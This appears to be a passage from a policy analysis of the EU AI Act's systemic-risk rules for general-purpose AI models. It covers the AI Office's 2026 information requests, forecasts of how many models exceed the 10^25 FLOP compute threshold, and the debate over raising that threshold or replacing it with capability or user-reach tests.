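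### The information requests of August 2026

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, describes two sets of questions to companies. It draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, who confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security, but did not name them or say how many there were. Separately, the AI Office had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Later reports lost this distinction, and some press reports give more than 30 as the number of companies that received the first formal requests.

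The 30 or more companies that received the EU's requests do not necessarily have a systemic-risk model, because the requests also covered copyright, and copyright duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the figure for all the requests together. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the EU wrote to dozens of companies after a series of AI incidents, which could suggest that they all develop dangerous models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, along with more than 30 others, but notes that the Commission has not published the full list. When Euractiv asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied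 immediately.

Even a full list of recipients would not show how many companies provide systemic-risk models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company with a systemic-risk model might have received no request if it had published its summary, answered any questions and stayed in regular contact with the Commission.

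The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These topics overlap closely with the duties in Article 55. The AI Office sent the extra questions only to systemic-risk providers, so it must have had a working idea of who they were. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives no number, but infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

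The Commission's best-documented dealings are with OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked both companies for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU.

### The missing official list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which could settle much of this. The article sets no deadline, and no list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission may well have received notifications for many models without publishing anything.

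A published list would still depend heavily on what companies declare. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the compute figures. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 would be left off the list, and outsiders would currently have little chance of proving the error.

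## What would change the number: the threshold, designation and training methods

### Forecasts for a fixed threshold

If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred models will probably exceed it within a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They gave a 90% chance that the true number would fall in that range. Their method treats the world's computing power as a budget and works out how many large models it can pay for:

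- They projected the total compute that developers will spend on AI. One earlier analysis had it growing 3.4 times a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3 times. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which comes to about 4.1 times a year.
- They assigned 40% of each year's total to training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments.
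- They divided the training budget among models according to their size relative to the year's largest training run, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.
- They counted the models above each threshold.

The largest training run of 2023 was Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it together used about 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90% of the year's total. That is enough compute for six models averaging 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When total training compute grows fourfold a year and the threshold stays fixed, each year adds more models above the threshold than the year before.

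Epoch AI built a similar projection in May 2025 but started from the largest training run, which it estimated from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment stalls, the 2030 figure falls to 61, and in a boom it rises to 528. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those medians would give about 118 models at the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 81, with a range of 45 to 148. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

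Neither forecast covers companies. Fifteen companies would have to average 11 models each to account for 165. The biggest laboratories could conceivably reach that, since OpenAI had eight models on Epoch AI's list by May 2025, but the twelve developers on the list averaged fewer than three. At that average, 165 models would come from 60 companies.

Kumar and Manning had to assume what share of each year's training compute goes to the largest run. If that share is half, at most two developers can train at that scale, compared with twenty if it is 5%. They adjusted the share because they expected more developers to reach the largest scales, so the closest thing to a company count in their work is an assumption.

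They also warn that their count of models is not a count of regulated models. It includes models that developers offer only in China, for example, and leaves out companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model.

### Keeping 10^25 or raising it to 10^26

The best reason to keep the present threshold is that developers can calculate whether a model will cross it before they start training, and plan accordingly. It also keeps a model under the rules after rivals overtake it. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than one trained with the same amount in 2023. But that argument for a fixed threshold fits poorly with the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. If the threshold stayed the same, the number of companies covered would also probably keep growing.

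In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the Chairs proposed that the Commission publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A company well behind the frontier would still count as a systemic-risk provider but would have much less to do.

On the evidence of May 2025, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut the group to between two and four companies, fewer than the Chairs' minimum of five. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) would have stayed above it. OpenAI and Google have eight models without an estimate between them, and either company would also have been covered if one of its models was large enough. Two of those eight, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the Chairs' examples of models subject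 to the duties. Mistral, whose highest estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, would have dropped out.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would keep the number of covered models low only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, so the tenfold increase would cut the forecast only by about half.

A disclosure from Anthropic has since weakened the case for 10^26. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement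 learning and other training after the first long run, so it is roughly comparable with the cumulative total in the Act.

A threshold of 10^26 would have left some of the most capable models of 2026 outside the presumption. Anthropic might still have been covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series and lowered the guess after Kaplan's post.

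Kaplan's statement is about models released in 2026, so it does not directly correct Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. But an overestimate by a factor of 1.5 would be enough to put that model below 10^26, and Grok-3 would then be the only model with an estimate above it. The disclosure changes little for Anthropic at the present threshold of 10^25, because a model just under 10^26 still exceeds it almost tenfold. It matters more for developers whose estimates are close to the threshold.

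### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

The threshold could also rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Of the compute rules, this one comes closest to the Chairs' idea of a small group at the front.

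The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Five of the twelve developers have a model above it: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's only model above it is Llama 4 Behemoth.

This rule's weakness is that one company's training run can change the legal position of all the others. Without Grok-3, the largest run on the list would be Claude Opus 4's, the threshold would fall to 1.5 × 10^25, and Zhipu, ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia would also be above it. A developer planning a model would need to know how much compute its rivals were using, which they usually keep secret. The rule would also have to release older models as the threshold rises, or 15 models a year would add up to 60 in four years. The Commission could avoid some of these problems by setting a new fixed number at regular intervals.

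### Why compute is a weaker guide to capability

All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. That is still broadly true, but several changes in how developers train models have made training compute a less reliable indicator of capability.

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capabilities from fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 was an early example, and Kaplan says algorithmic progress is why Anthropic could train leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

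Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards good results, has a similar effect. It follows pre-training, and Kaplan published data that separate the two stages. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic did not run all the tests with the same settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

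Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the EU threshold, but it may add more capability per operation than compute used for pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ widely in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which suggests but does not prove that they caused it.

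Distillation widens the gap, since the developer of a distilled model may leave the compute used to train the parent model out of the total. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) expected distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk, and they asked the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which could both gain from a change, supported the project, but the technical argument is still sound.

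Cheaper training allows more companies to build very capable models, but it also allows them to do so with less than 10^25 FLOP. The number of companies above the threshold could therefore stay modest while the number whose models have dangerous capabilities grows.

### Classifying by capability or by number of users

Testing capabilities directly would follow the Act's definition most closely. It would cover efficient models below the compute threshold and exclude old ones that no longer compare with the best. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies on this by outside scientists on 10 October 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). One study proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines the role of safety benchmarks.

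A threshold based on how a model's scores compare with the leader's would be hard to apply, because nobody can test a model before it exists and scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on its index, with an error range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator could not easily tell whether a model scoring a few points lower was equally capable. The number of companies covered would depend on how far behind the leader a model could be and still count. A small gap might cover only three or four companies, while a large one could cover every serious developer.

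A test based on a model's number of users would address a different kind of risk. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) focus on biases, such as a political slant, that do little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They consider such harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities but almost certain to be happening already, and a model need not be advanced to cause them.

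Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Each month, companies that offer models to many users would report how many people had sent a model more than a set number of requests, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. They reject downloads and social media mentions as substitutes because these do not measure use, and surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

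Röttger and colleagues leave the thresholds open but suggest that the relevant scale is probably millions of users. At that level, a reach test would probably add few companies, since several of the most popular chatbots belong to developers already above 10^25 FLOP. The Act's existing presumption about reach starts far lower, at 10,000 business users. If the Commission made that the main test, the total could rise well past 15. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on reach alone would burden more providers and could distract from the gravest risks. They treat reach as one criterion among several, and their proposals do not represent the Commission's position.

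The Commission can already designate models below the compute threshold on either ground, but it has to justify each designation itself. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to designate some leading Claude models one at a time to keep them under the rules, which would take expert staff. In July 2025 the Chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to monitor developments at the frontier.

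### How the Commission has handled an update

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Officials were looking for alternatives to the compute test before the duties applied. In February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining the test. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July the Commission had a plan to update the threshold and intended to brief member states on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher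 threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, for the reasons given in the Chairs' statement.

The Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital law, and its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 left it unchanged. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining that the proposal had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

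In February 2026 an internal document set out the Commission's priorities for the year. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. But the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reported this. It was unclear whether the lower priority ruled out new criteria in 2026. Putting the threshold first is awkward because raising it would make the Commission rely more on designation.

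Two months later the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The final Omnibus did not change the presumption, and no delegated act raising the threshold appears to be public as of early December 2026.
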